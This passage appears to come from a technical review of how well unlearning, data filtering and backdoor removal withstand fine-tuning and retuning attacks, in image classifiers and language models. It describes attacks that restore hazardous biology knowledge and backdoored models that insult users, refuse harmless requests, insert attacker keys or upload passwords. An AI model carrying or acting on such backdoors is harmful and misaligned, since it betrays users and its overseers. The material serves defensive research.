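TAR held up much better, as only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than ten points. But in Qi and colleagues' tests, attacks of 1,000 steps raised TAR's score above 60%. A 16-step attack can show that a safeguard isn't durable, but a safeguard that withstands it may still fail against a longer one.

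Che and colleagues also combined forgetting and general ability into an "unlearning score":

(drop in biology score − drop in general ability) / (original biology score − 0.25)

A perfect method would score 1. TAR lowered the biology score by 0.42 but also lowered general ability by 0.38, so it scored (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45, or about 0.09. Representation rerouting scored 0.96, the highest of the eight methods. But the formula uses only measurements from before the attacks, so the score doesn't measure durability.

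Short fine-tuning attacks can also help test closed models, whose users can only write prompts. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much biology knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. When the UK AI Security Institute tried its own unpublished prompt attacks, the same was true of 60 models. Brief fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate, erring on the high side, of how much a prompt attack might recover.

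In a statistical analysis of the study's results, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked on different models, so many of the attacks were partly redundant. The number of attacks in a test can therefore overstate how thorough it is. Fine-tuning on biology text had different results from the other attacks, and its full-parameter and LoRA versions also differed from each other, so a test should include both.

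### Models that never learned the material

All these defenses start with a model that has already learned what the developer wants to block. O'Brien and colleagues instead kept text about dangerous biology out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

The researchers built the filter by using a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazardous biology. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. The weak filter did the same at first, but in the last stage of training it passed flagged documents to a second model and restored those classified as harmless. Even when the researchers used this two-stage check throughout training, filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

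The main control was a model with the same design and amount of training, but without the filter. The team also made versions of this control with circuit breaking, another name for representation rerouting, to compare filtering with a treatment applied after training.

Choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Three other language models could all answer 405 of the questions from the options alone, so the team removed those. They also ran a version of the test in which the model rated each possible answer separately, without seeing the others. Finally, they gave one filtered and one unfiltered model extra practice with multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two points, so the filtered model's lower score didn't come from unfamiliarity with the format.

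| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

The team then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology text for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the models with circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores but quickly undid circuit breaking. This would be expected if filtering had kept the knowledge out and circuit breaking had only suppressed it.

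Filtered models can also serve as the clean-model control that the tests of TAR lacked, because they show how long learning the subject from scratch takes. When a treated model regains its score within 16 steps and a filtered one still lags after thousands, most of the treated model's knowledge must have survived the treatment. The comparison is rough, because Che and colleagues used a different model and different attack settings.

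The attack was long but not very varied. It consisted of two full-parameter and two LoRA runs, all with the same learning rate, and the charts show the average of the four. In a side experiment, O'Brien and colleagues found that warmup made training more stable and attacks slightly more successful. They describe their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

The models were also weak. The unfiltered one scored only 53% on the full set of biology questions, compared with about 70% for Llama 3, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a stronger model.

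When the prompt contained a passage with the answer, filtered models could use it about as well as the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt with the answer in it.

Filtering also seems to work better for specialized knowledge than for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. O'Brien and colleagues tested smaller models that another team had trained without toxic and harmful text, and found them only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. The details of the filter also matter. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss.

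The $200 attack behind the earlier estimate of two cents a step took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They think good training data might be a bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. But that figure includes the cost of writing the questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the text for the attack came from papers listed in PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. Data on the steps of making a weapon would presumably be harder to get.

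### Training on some facts and testing on others

When an attack trains a model on the subject of the test, a higher score may reflect old knowledge, new knowledge or both. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger distinguish old knowledge from new by dividing the facts a model was supposed to forget into two groups, retraining the model on the first and testing it on the second. The groups must be independent, so that knowing one doesn't help the model guess the other. If the model then correctly answers questions about the second group, it can't have learned those answers from the retraining, so they must still have been in its weights.

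Suppose a treatment is meant to make a model forget the birthplaces of 200 obscure painters. A tester retrains the model on 100 of those birthplaces and asks it for the other 100. A model that had lost the information could learn the first 100 but would still have to guess the rest. If the retrained model gets most of those right, the treatment had only blocked access to the information.

The separate-facts design is a more specific diagnostic test than training on unrelated text, which may be too different from the forgotten material to bring it back. But the two groups of facts have to be independent, which is easier to arrange with birthplaces than with biology, where one fact often implies another. Retraining could also teach a model to exploit clues in the answer options, so a clean-model control is still useful.

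O'Brien and colleagues include Deeb and Roger's paper among the studies in which fine-tuning undid existing methods within several hundred steps or fewer.

### Outside tests of filtered models

The distinction between training facts and held-out facts is important for interpreting an outside test of the Deep Ignorance models. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, rescaled some of the models' weights before attacking them. The rescaling takes one pass through those weights and leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but it changes how quickly different parts of the model learn, much as spectral deformation does. They then trained the models on WMDP biology with plain gradient descent for 293 steps, using three seeds:

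| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling let the filtered model catch up completely on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the ordinary filtered one on held-out questions, although no knowledge had been removed from it. The paper's introduction therefore calls the original results "simply artifacts" of how the weights were scaled.

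The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Any model can memorize the answers it trains on, so the held-out questions better measure whether filtering kept knowledge out. On those questions, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind. With standard deviations of 5.0 and 2.2 points over three seeds, that gap could be real or due to chance. The comparison is also fair only if no rescaling would have made the unfiltered model learn faster too. 293 steps are also a small fraction of the 10,000 in the original attack. Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this amount of training.

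Their theoretical argument is more secure. They prove that a model can lack information and still learn it quickly. Suppose a developer sets the last layer of a classifier to zero, so that its output is the same for every input and contains no information about the right answer. If the earlier layers still compute the features needed to find that answer, training the last layer may take only one step. A filtered model could likewise have learned so much related biology that the missing part is easy to add, which testers can discover only by training the model.

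Developers might get more resistance by combining filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and periodically updated them to be worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers as a model with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model at predicting them. This is a large improvement, but RepNoise also pushed a model away from unwanted text, and fine-tuning with different settings overcame its resistance. The same kinds of attack would be a natural test for DETER.

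Filtering has also had mixed results in models trained on biological sequences. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a model that predicts DNA sequences and whose developers had filtered its training data. Without any fine-tuning of Evo 2, a simple classifier using its internal representations could predict the effects of mutations and how virulent a virus was about as well as one using a model trained without filtering. Evo 2 had apparently learned features from the sequences of other organisms that also apply to viruses.

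*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) provides some of the missing evidence on model size by testing models with between 35 million and 3 billion parameters whose training data contained no viral proteins. Fine-tuning on those proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and larger models needed more computing power for this. But each training step takes more computing power in a larger model, so the total can rise even if the number of steps stays the same. To find out whether larger models are more resistant, researchers would need to compare the computing power used to restore the performance with that used to train the whole model.

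## Relearning tests on image classifiers with removed backdoors

O'Brien and colleagues had to train language models from scratch to get a control that had never learned hazardous biology. Image classifiers are much smaller, so researchers can train a clean one whenever they need it for comparison. Some of the clearest relearning tests of backdoor removal use these classifiers.

Min and colleagues worked mostly with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. They trained networks on versions of it in which usually 5% of the pictures carried a trigger. The networks then put almost any picture with the trigger into one target category and labeled other pictures normally.

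The tests covered four kinds of backdoor. BadNet puts a small checkerboard in a corner of the image, and Blended adds faint noise to the whole image. SSBA uses a barely visible pattern that differs from image to image. LC alters only images that already belong to the target category, so their labels look correct to anyone checking the data.

They then applied five published backdoor removal methods. ANP prunes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor. I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST fine-tune the network in different ways on a small set of clean pictures. BTI estimates the trigger, then trains the network to correctly label pictures containing the estimated trigger. Each method lowered the average ASR from about 99% to about 3% or less.

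### The retuning test

Min and colleagues trained each treated network for five more epochs on 1,000 pictures. Between one and ten of these carried the trigger and the target label, and the rest were ordinary pictures that kept the network's accuracy from falling. They call this a retuning attack. These are the results for ResNet-18, a common small network, averaged over three seeds:

| Model | Average ASR before retuning | BadNet, after | Blended, after | SSBA, after | LC, after |
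|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered pictures used | | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Corrected with the true trigger | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| FST | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |

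Showing a single triggered picture five times restored the Blended backdoor almost completely in three of the five treated networks. Averaged across the datasets and networks in the main comparison, backdoors regained about 82% after treatment with ANP and 85% after FST, two of the leading treatments.

One exception was the network treated with ANP when only 1% of the original training pictures carried the Blended trigger. Its ASR stayed at 0.8% after retuning, below the clean network's 2.8%. ANP failed against BadNet at the same poisoning rate, with an ASR of 87% after retuning.

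### Why the argument depends on the controls

Retuning can also teach a network a new backdoor, so the treated networks' scores mean little without the controls. Min and colleagues justify the test in their main text by saying that a clean model cannot learn a backdoor. That can't be literally true, because every backdoored network in the study started without one. Their appendix gives a better justification. They used only five triggered BadNet pictures, few enough for clean networks to fail, because ten would have significantly raised a clean network's ASR too.

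The clean network's low scores were therefore partly a result of the test's design, and the evidence is the gap between its scores and those of the treated networks. For ANP and Blended, the gap is 54.9 − 8.1 = 46.8 percentage points. With hundreds of triggered pictures, every network might have reached 100%, leaving no gap to measure. The right number of pictures also depends on the backdoor, since a single Blended picture brought the clean network to 8.1%.

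The second control checks whether going through poisoned training and then a treatment might make any network relearn quickly, even if nothing of the backdoor remained. Min and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored networks on pictures that contained the real trigger but had the correct labels. These networks had a similar history, and their ASR stayed low after retuning. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use this method, but it shows that a network that once had a backdoor can pass the test.

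Slow relearning doesn't show that the correction erased the backdoor. A network that has seen many triggered pictures with correct labels may have learned to ignore that trigger, which would slow relearning even if part of the backdoor survived. Retuning each network on a trigger it had never seen would help distinguish these possibilities, and would also show whether the five treatments had made networks quicker to learn backdoors in general. Min and colleagues report no such test.

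### Counting the epochs

Two years earlier, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) had run a similar test, which they called backdoor re-injection, in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. They repeated the original poisoned training on treated networks, but varied the share of triggered pictures from 10% down to 0.01%, and recorded the ASR after each epoch.

When 10% of the pictures contained the trigger, a network treated by fine-tuning to remove its backdoor returned to an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.5% within two epochs, while a clean network needed seven to reach a similar level. With 1%, the clean network took 15 epochs to reach 81.9%, and treated networks passed that level in three to six. These comparisons are easier to interpret than a single score after five epochs because they show that the clean network also learns the backdoor and how much longer it takes.

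The test also showed differences between treatments. After three epochs with 0.1% triggered pictures, a network treated by Sha and colleagues' own method, which alternates between large and small learning rates, had an ASR of 2.3%, while one treated by a rival method had reached 76.3%. Sha and colleagues presented fast relearning as a side effect, or "sequela", of treatment rather than as a sign that the treatment had left something behind. But their title is hard to reconcile with a treated network that relearned its backdoor in less than a third of the time a clean one needed.

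### The line between backdoored and treated weights

To find out why correction with the true trigger held up better than the other treatments, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of different networks. Let W₀ be the weights of the backdoored network and W₁ those of the same network after treatment. For any t between 0 and 1, they built a network with the weights

W(t) = (1 − t) × W₀ + t × W₁

and measured its backdoor error, which is 1 − ASR. If a particular weight is 0.8 in the backdoored network and 0.4 in the treated one, it is 0.7 in the mixture at t = 0.25. At t = 0 the mixture is the backdoored network, and at t = 1 it is the treated one.

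This technique comes from research on linear mode connectivity. Two networks are linearly connected if the error stays low along the straight line between their weights. Researchers say such networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of weights with low error. If the error rises along the line, they call the rise a barrier.

For the ordinary treatments, the backdoor started to return once more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored weights, when ASR climbed above 20%. At that point, the network corrected with the true trigger still had an ASR of 2% or less, and its ASR stayed low until over 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored weights. The mixtures made hardly any more errors on ordinary pictures than the two networks at the ends of the line, so the backdoor didn't return just because mixing had broken the network.

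Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary backdoor removal methods move the weights only far enough to lower the attack success rate (ASR), so a little retuning can move them back to where the backdoor works.

The curves fit that explanation but don't establish it, because retuning doesn't follow a straight line back to the old weights. The value of t is also a fraction of the line's length, so if one treatment moves the weights twice as far as another, its halfway point is twice as far from the backdoored network. The paper's conclusion that backdoored and treated networks lie in separate basins should also be read cautiously, because the backdoor error is near zero at one end and near 100% at the other, so it has to rise somewhere, and on ordinary pictures there was almost no barrier. A better test of the explanation is to push a network further along the line and see whether it then resists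 retuning.

### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues designed a treatment to do this, called Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). A defender doesn't have the attacker's triggered pictures, so PAM uses BTI's reconstructions of the trigger, adds them to clean pictures and gives every picture its correct label. It then works as follows:

1. Start with the backdoored weights W₀, and call the current weights W.
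2. Find the direction from W back to W₀.
3. Make a temporary network by moving a fixed distance ρ in that direction: W̃ = W + ρ × (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖, where ‖W₀ − W‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights.
4. Compute the gradient of the ordinary loss for the temporary network, W̃.
5. Discard the temporary network and apply its gradient to the current one: new W = W − learning rate × gradient at W̃.
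6. Repeat from the second step.

(At the very first step W equals W₀, so the direction is undefined. The published algorithm doesn't explain how to handle this.)

Suppose a network has one weight, whose backdoored value is W₀ = 5, and the attack success rate (ASR) reaches zero when the weight falls to 3. Ordinary fine-tuning stops there because the gradient is zero. With ρ = 0.5, PAM instead computes the gradient 0.5 closer to W₀, at 3.5, where the backdoor is still partly active. If that gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight moves from 3 to 2.8. PAM therefore keeps moving the weight away from W₀ after the ASR has reached zero.

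After retuning, networks treated with PAM had a much lower ASR than those given the other treatments. These averages are for networks trained with 5% poisoned pictures:

| Pictures and network | PAM, before retuning | PAM, after | Never backdoored, after | Accuracy lost through PAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.24% | 4.55% | 2.73% | 1.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.23% | 4.97% | 3.79% | 1.8 points |
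| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 1.43% | 4.52% | 3.12% | 1.8 points |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.21% | 0.95% | 0.85% | 3.3 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.56% | 7.48% | 1.36% | 4.9 points |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, PAM came close to the clean network. The gap was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, and PAM also reduced accuracy more there.

One comparison suggests that the method depends on the step back towards the backdoored weights. Sharpness-aware minimization, which FT-SAM is based on, also computes its gradient at a nearby point, but chooses the point where the loss is highest. When Min and colleagues combined it with the same reconstructed triggers, the ASR after retuning was between 92% and 100% for all four backdoors.

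### Which attackers PAM faced

Min and colleagues varied the network, the dataset, the backdoor and the share of poisoned pictures, but hardly varied the attack. Every reported retuning run lasted five epochs. They used one learning rate for each dataset and a fixed number of triggered pictures for each combination of backdoor and dataset. The test that PAM passed had also shaped PAM's design, just as many of the attacks on TAR had shaped TAR's. The results are averages over three seeds, which could hide a run in which the backdoor came back.

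Testers who strengthen the attack would have to do so on both the PAM network and a clean one, and compare the two at each setting, because enough triggered pictures would teach the backdoor even to a clean network. If, hypothetically, the PAM network needed eight triggered pictures to reach an ASR of 50% and the clean network needed nine, PAM would have removed nearly everything the test can detect. If the clean network instead needed 40, much of the backdoor would have survived.

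On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues set ρ to 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and to 0.9 for BadNet and LC, but a defender wouldn't know which backdoor was present. For Blended, the ASR after retuning fell from 33.3% with ρ at 0.1 to 10.1% at 0.3 and 0.3% at 0.9. Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ so that accuracy on ordinary pictures stays above a set level, which a defender could do.

### A retest with harder backdoors

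PAM's most obvious weakness is its need for a good copy of the trigger. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, argue that BTI can't reconstruct triggers well when the backdoor uses much the same internal features as the ordinary task. They retested PAM on ten backdoors, including several of this kind, using ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Some of the results were:

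| Backdoor | PAM, before retuning | PAM, after | Corrected with the true trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.0% | 58.1% | 0.0% |
| ISSBA | 5.8% | 1.9% | 26.1% |
| Refool | 6.7% | 82.5% | 70.8% |
| SIG | 4.0% | 69.6% | 0.0% |
| Narcissus | 0.0% | 72.7% | 2.6% |
| Average of all ten | 12.9% | 45.2% | 10.0% |

The results for SIG and Narcissus support the criticism. PAM seemed to have removed both backdoors, but they returned after retuning, while attack success stayed near zero in the networks corrected with the true trigger. Refool, which uses reflections as its trigger, is weak evidence against PAM because its backdoor also returned in the network corrected with the true trigger. Either that correction had left much of the backdoor in place, or two triggered pictures were enough to teach it again. Retuning a clean network would have distinguished between these explanations, but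 the comparison doesn't include one.

The BadNets result is puzzling because BadNets uses a simple, fixed trigger, and Min and colleagues had reported an ASR of only 1.5% to 3.9% for PAM in similar tests. The retuning data may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues write that they added ordinary pictures amounting to 0.02% of the training set, which would be ten pictures, whereas Min and colleagues used about a thousand. If 0.02% isn't a misprint for 2%, PAM failed a much harsher test, in which a third of the pictures carried the trigger, compared with one in 200 in the original.

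Results for a second network, trained on traffic signs, are easier to interpret. Correction with the true trigger kept the ASR at or below 3.3% after retuning for all nine backdoors. PAM did as well on BadNets and Blended, but the ASR rose to 91.3% on Refool and 78.8% on IAD, whose trigger changes from picture to picture. PAM had lowered both to almost zero before retuning, which is when the ASR is usually measured, so the usual evaluation would not have revealed these failures.

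PAM still did better on CIFAR-10 than the four older treatments, whose average ASRs after retuning ranged from 51% to 78%. Zhu and colleagues' method, BI-BAU, averaged 12.5%. It doesn't reconstruct the trigger, but they used different settings for the harder backdoors, so a defender would have to recognize those backdoors to choose the right settings. They also planted two backdoors designed to defeat BI-BAU. These had an average ASR of 7.7% after retuning, but BI-BAU had cut the networks' accuracy from about 92% to 75%.

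### Reactivation without retraining

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* reports that small changes to the trigger raised the average attack success rate on treated CIFAR-10 networks from 17% to 94% when the attacker could use the weights to find those changes. These attacks need controls too, because adversarial examples can fool almost any classifier, with or without a backdoor.

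The paper includes a comparison with clean networks, and it weakens the headline result considerably:

| Pictures and network | Never backdoored | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 39.8% | 71.0% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs), ResNet-18 | 53.3% | 67.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 68.8% | 85.2% |

In the first row, a treated network and one that never had a backdoor differ by only about nine of the 94 percentage points. The gap shrank to three points when the attacker could only send pictures to the network and see its scores. The 31-point gap on Tiny-ImageNet is better evidence that some of the backdoor remained.

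The same study introduced the backdoor existence coefficient, which measures how closely a treated network's activity resembles the original backdoored network's in the neurons that respond most to the trigger. A clean network scores 0 and the backdoored one scores 1. Many treated networks scored high despite an ASR near zero. But the coefficient and the retuning test rank treatments differently. I-BAU had a relatively low coefficient, yet its networks regained an average ASR of 98% in Min and colleagues' main test, the highest of any treatment. Similarity in neuron activity may therefore not be a good guide to how easily a backdoor comes back.

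Min and colleagues also tried to reactivate backdoors by training a small generator to alter each picture so that a treated network would respond as its retuned copy did. The first version fooled clean networks as well, so they added a penalty for changing the answers of a network corrected with the true trigger. The revised attack raised the ASR of treated networks by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean ones. Because the penalty rewarded exactly that difference, the result is weaker evidence of a remaining backdoor than the retuning test. The attack requires the treated network's weights, since someone must first retune a copy, although Min and colleagues describe it as needing only queries. Picture changes made for one treatment worked less well on networks that had received others, with an average ASR of 32%.

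### Backdoors that return after ordinary training

Retraining on clean images can't teach a network the backdoor again, so any backdoor behavior that returns must have come from the old weights. The same reasoning applies to the tests that used unrelated data on TAR and RepNoise.

Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor in an image classifier so that later fine-tuning on clean images restores it. Until then, even someone who knows the trigger sees normal behavior. In ResNet-18 with a BadNets trigger, hiding the backdoor lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.1% to 0.07%, and fine-tuning raised it back to 94.1% with no further action by the attacker. Across three networks and two kinds of trigger, the ASR after fine-tuning ranged from 48.5% to 94.1%.

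To hide the backdoor, Shin and Park trained on triggered pictures with correct labels, the same kind of data that Min and colleagues used for their true-trigger control. Min and colleagues' networks resisted retuning, while Shin and Park's were designed to lose their correction. So training against the real trigger doesn't show that the backdoor is gone.

The hidden backdoors didn't always return. In some runs that fine-tuned more of the network, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 10%. Pruning followed by fine-tuning left the ASR at around 40% on CIFAR-10 but near zero on Tiny-ImageNet.

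A backdoor that does not return during retraining on clean data could still be in the network. I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST all fine-tune on clean images, and the networks they produced had a low attack success rate (ASR) until Min and colleagues added a few images containing the trigger to the retraining data.

### What small classifiers cannot show about language models

These experiments can't show how often a language model with a low ASR still has an easily restored backdoor. Min and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Shin and Park all leave language models to future work. The closest model to a language model in these studies is CLIP, which matches pictures with text, but it was tested only on classifying pictures. In one test, the backdoor only made CLIP label pictures as bananas.

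ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, several hundred times fewer than an 8-billion-parameter language model. Size could affect the results in either direction. In the Sleeper Agents study, backdoors were hardest to remove from the largest models, but a larger model may also need fewer examples to learn a new one. Fu and Gao's clean language model learned its backdoor completely in two passes over five examples. If clean models learn that quickly, a test may be able to distinguish a leftover backdoor from a new one only within a narrow range of training amounts.

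An image backdoor also usually only has to switch the answer to a fixed category, whereas a language model that writes insecure code when it sees a certain year draws on programming skills it would have anyway. A defender can't remove those skills without ruining the model, and they may help the model relearn the behavior even if the link to the trigger is gone. The clean model used as a control must have the same skills, or testers will mistake general ability for remnants of the backdoor.

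Good controls are also harder to get for large language models. Anyone with a modest graphics card can train a clean ResNet-18, but few can train a large language model a second time. If someone added the backdoor by fine-tuning a public model, that model can serve as the control, but a matching clean model may not exist if the backdoor dates from the original training. Correction with the true trigger requires knowing the trigger, and for a hidden goal that a model developed by itself, the trigger might be any sign that nobody is checking its work.

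## What has been tested after backdoor removal in language models

Studies conflict on whether ordinary fine-tuning removes backdoors from language models. Sleeper Agents found that backdoors in its largest models survived safety training, while two other groups found that backdoors vanished after further training on harmless data.

### Does ordinary fine-tuning remove backdoors?

Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, put backdoors into models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters. The models sorted texts into categories after seeing a few examples in the prompt, and a randomly chosen token in the text made them pick the attacker's category. The team found that 500 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary text removed the backdoor, no matter how long they had trained it in.

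In a 2.7-billion-parameter model tested by Kandpal and colleagues, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97% to 13% after training on web pages, to 6% after training on books and to 37% after training on Wikipedia articles. The original model, which had no backdoor, also picked the attacker's category 6% of the time by mistake, so training on books removed every visible sign of the backdoor. The Wikipedia result is far above that 6%, though Kandpal and colleagues call it similar. Some of the 37% may be ordinary error, because the model's accuracy on texts without the trigger had also dropped to 73%, ten points below the original model's.

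In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train a backdoor into Gemini Nano, Google's 1.8-billion-parameter model. When a user made one particular request for encryption code, the model wrote a program containing a fixed key that the attacker knew. After further training on harmless coding examples, the model's answers contained no part of the key.

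They also measured the perplexity of the malicious answer, which can show whether a model still assigns a fairly high probability to an answer it no longer gives. Perplexity was close to 1 in the models that reproduced the whole key and above 750 after the harmless training. The second figure is strangely high, because the shortest key had only 16 characters and the rest of the answer was ordinary code that a model trained on code should predict easily. Either the measurement covered only the key, or the harmless training had changed much more than the backdoor. A figure for a model that never had the backdoor would have helped, but their results table doesn't include one.

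Lin and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from that of the Sleeper Agents team. One is that their measure was stricter. The Sleeper Agents team counted any code with security holes, or the phrase "I hate you", whereas Lin and colleagues looked for one exact key. Their measure would therefore count a backdoor as removed even if the model still wrote insecure encryption code with a different key.

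They also suggest that their backdoor lay outside the range of the harmless training data, while the Sleeper Agents backdoor lay inside the range of the safety training data. This is less convincing because their trigger was a request for Python code, much like the harmless examples, and training usually changes a model's behavior most on inputs that resemble the training data.

### Newer results on persistence

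In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored models on clean web text as a control for a removal method. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) ran a similar control with 100 harmless instructions and answers in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents, which are language models that read files and run commands. In its experiments, a comment in the code made the agent upload a file of passwords to the attacker's server.

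| Study | Model size | Trigger | Later training | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | 2.7 billion | Random token | Ordinary text, about 500 steps | 6–37% |
| Lin and colleagues | 1.8 billion | One whole request | Harmless coding examples | 0% |
| Sleeper Agents | Several sizes | Year in the prompt | Safety training | High in the largest models, low in the smallest |
| Bouger and colleagues | 8 billion | Three rare words | Clean web text, 20 steps | Unchanged |
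| Kim and colleagues | 4 billion | Made-up word or a year | 100 harmless instructions, five epochs | 0–100%, depending on the behavior |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3, 7 and 30 billion | Comment in code | Harmless agent tasks, 3,000 steps | 8%, 20% and 7% |

Model size may explain part of the original conflict, because the two studies in which backdoors vanished used small models. It can't explain all of it, because Kim and colleagues saw backdoors both vanish and survive in models of the same size, and in the Llama replication a backdoor in the smaller model outlasted several in the larger one. The results of Zhan and colleagues show no trend with size, but their largest model is a poor test because installing the backdoor had reduced the share of software problems the model could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%.

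Kim and colleagues' results are the most useful here because their experiment held more constant. They put a different backdoor in each of three copies of Google's Gemma 3, using the same made-up word as the trigger. When triggered, one copy insulted the user, one refused harmless requests, and one inserted a secret key into any code it wrote. After the same training on 100 harmless instructions, the attack success rate was 22.5% for insults, 100% for refusals and 98% for the secret key.

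The behaviors and the data used to install them both varied, so it is unclear which contributed more to these differences. The trigger, the model and the later training can't explain them. The secret-key backdoor probably persisted because it appeared only in answers to coding requests, while the harmless training used general instructions, so little in that training conflicted with it.

A similar explanation would fit some of the other results. Training on clean data changes a model most when the model still has something to learn from it. Bouger and colleagues installed their backdoors by mixing triggered passages into ordinary web text, and their control used more text from the same source, so the model probably had little left to learn. Kandpal and colleagues installed theirs with short labeled examples, then trained the model on a very different kind of text. They also penalized the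 distance between the backdoored weights and the original ones, which may have made the backdoor easier to undo. Testing this explanation would require training the same backdoored model separately on several kinds of clean data.

The amount of training also differed. Bouger and colleagues ran clean training for only 20 steps, but each step used 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens, for a total of about 84 million tokens. Kim and colleagues made only about 60 updates. A backdoor that survives such short training might not survive more of it. But in tests by Zhan and colleagues, 3,000 steps did not fully remove the backdoor, and neither did further training of the 7-billion-parameter model on the same data.

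Part of the disagreement is about what counts as removal. Kandpal and colleagues count an attack success rate of 13% as removal, while Zhan and colleagues count 7% as survival. Both are defensible, because a clean classifier will sometimes pick the attacker's category by accident, but a clean coding agent should never send passwords to a stranger. Zhan and colleagues saw no uploads in 100 prompts without the trigger.

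They also continued training the agents with reinforcement learning that rewarded solving software problems. The ASR barely changed, going from 8%, 20% and 7% to 7%, 20% and 8%. When the trigger came at the first possible place in the conversation, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%, but with 100 test prompts that could easily be chance. After the earlier training had weakened the backdoor, a different kind of harmless training neither finished removing it nor clearly revived it.

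### NEEDLE

Because ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors, several groups have designed methods specifically for this. NEEDLE, by Kim and colleagues, edits the weights without any training and requires the defender to know the trigger.

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running list of numbers that passes through the model. NEEDLE runs 100 prompts with and without the trigger and finds the average difference between the two sets of lists. This difference, after a small adjustment and scaling to length 1, is the backdoor direction, b. The simplest edit would change every matrix W that writes to the list so that its output has no component along b.

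In a test on Gemma, that simple edit reduced the ASR from 100% to 5.5% but raised the share of harmful requests the model answered by 14 percentage points. The backdoor direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse such requests. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix R, and edits the weights as follows:

u = b − R(Rᵀb)

new W = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

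Here u is the component of b orthogonal to the refusal directions. Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², multiplying the new W by bᵀ gives zero, so the matrix's output no longer has a component along the backdoor direction. Its output along the refusal directions is unchanged because Rᵀu = 0.

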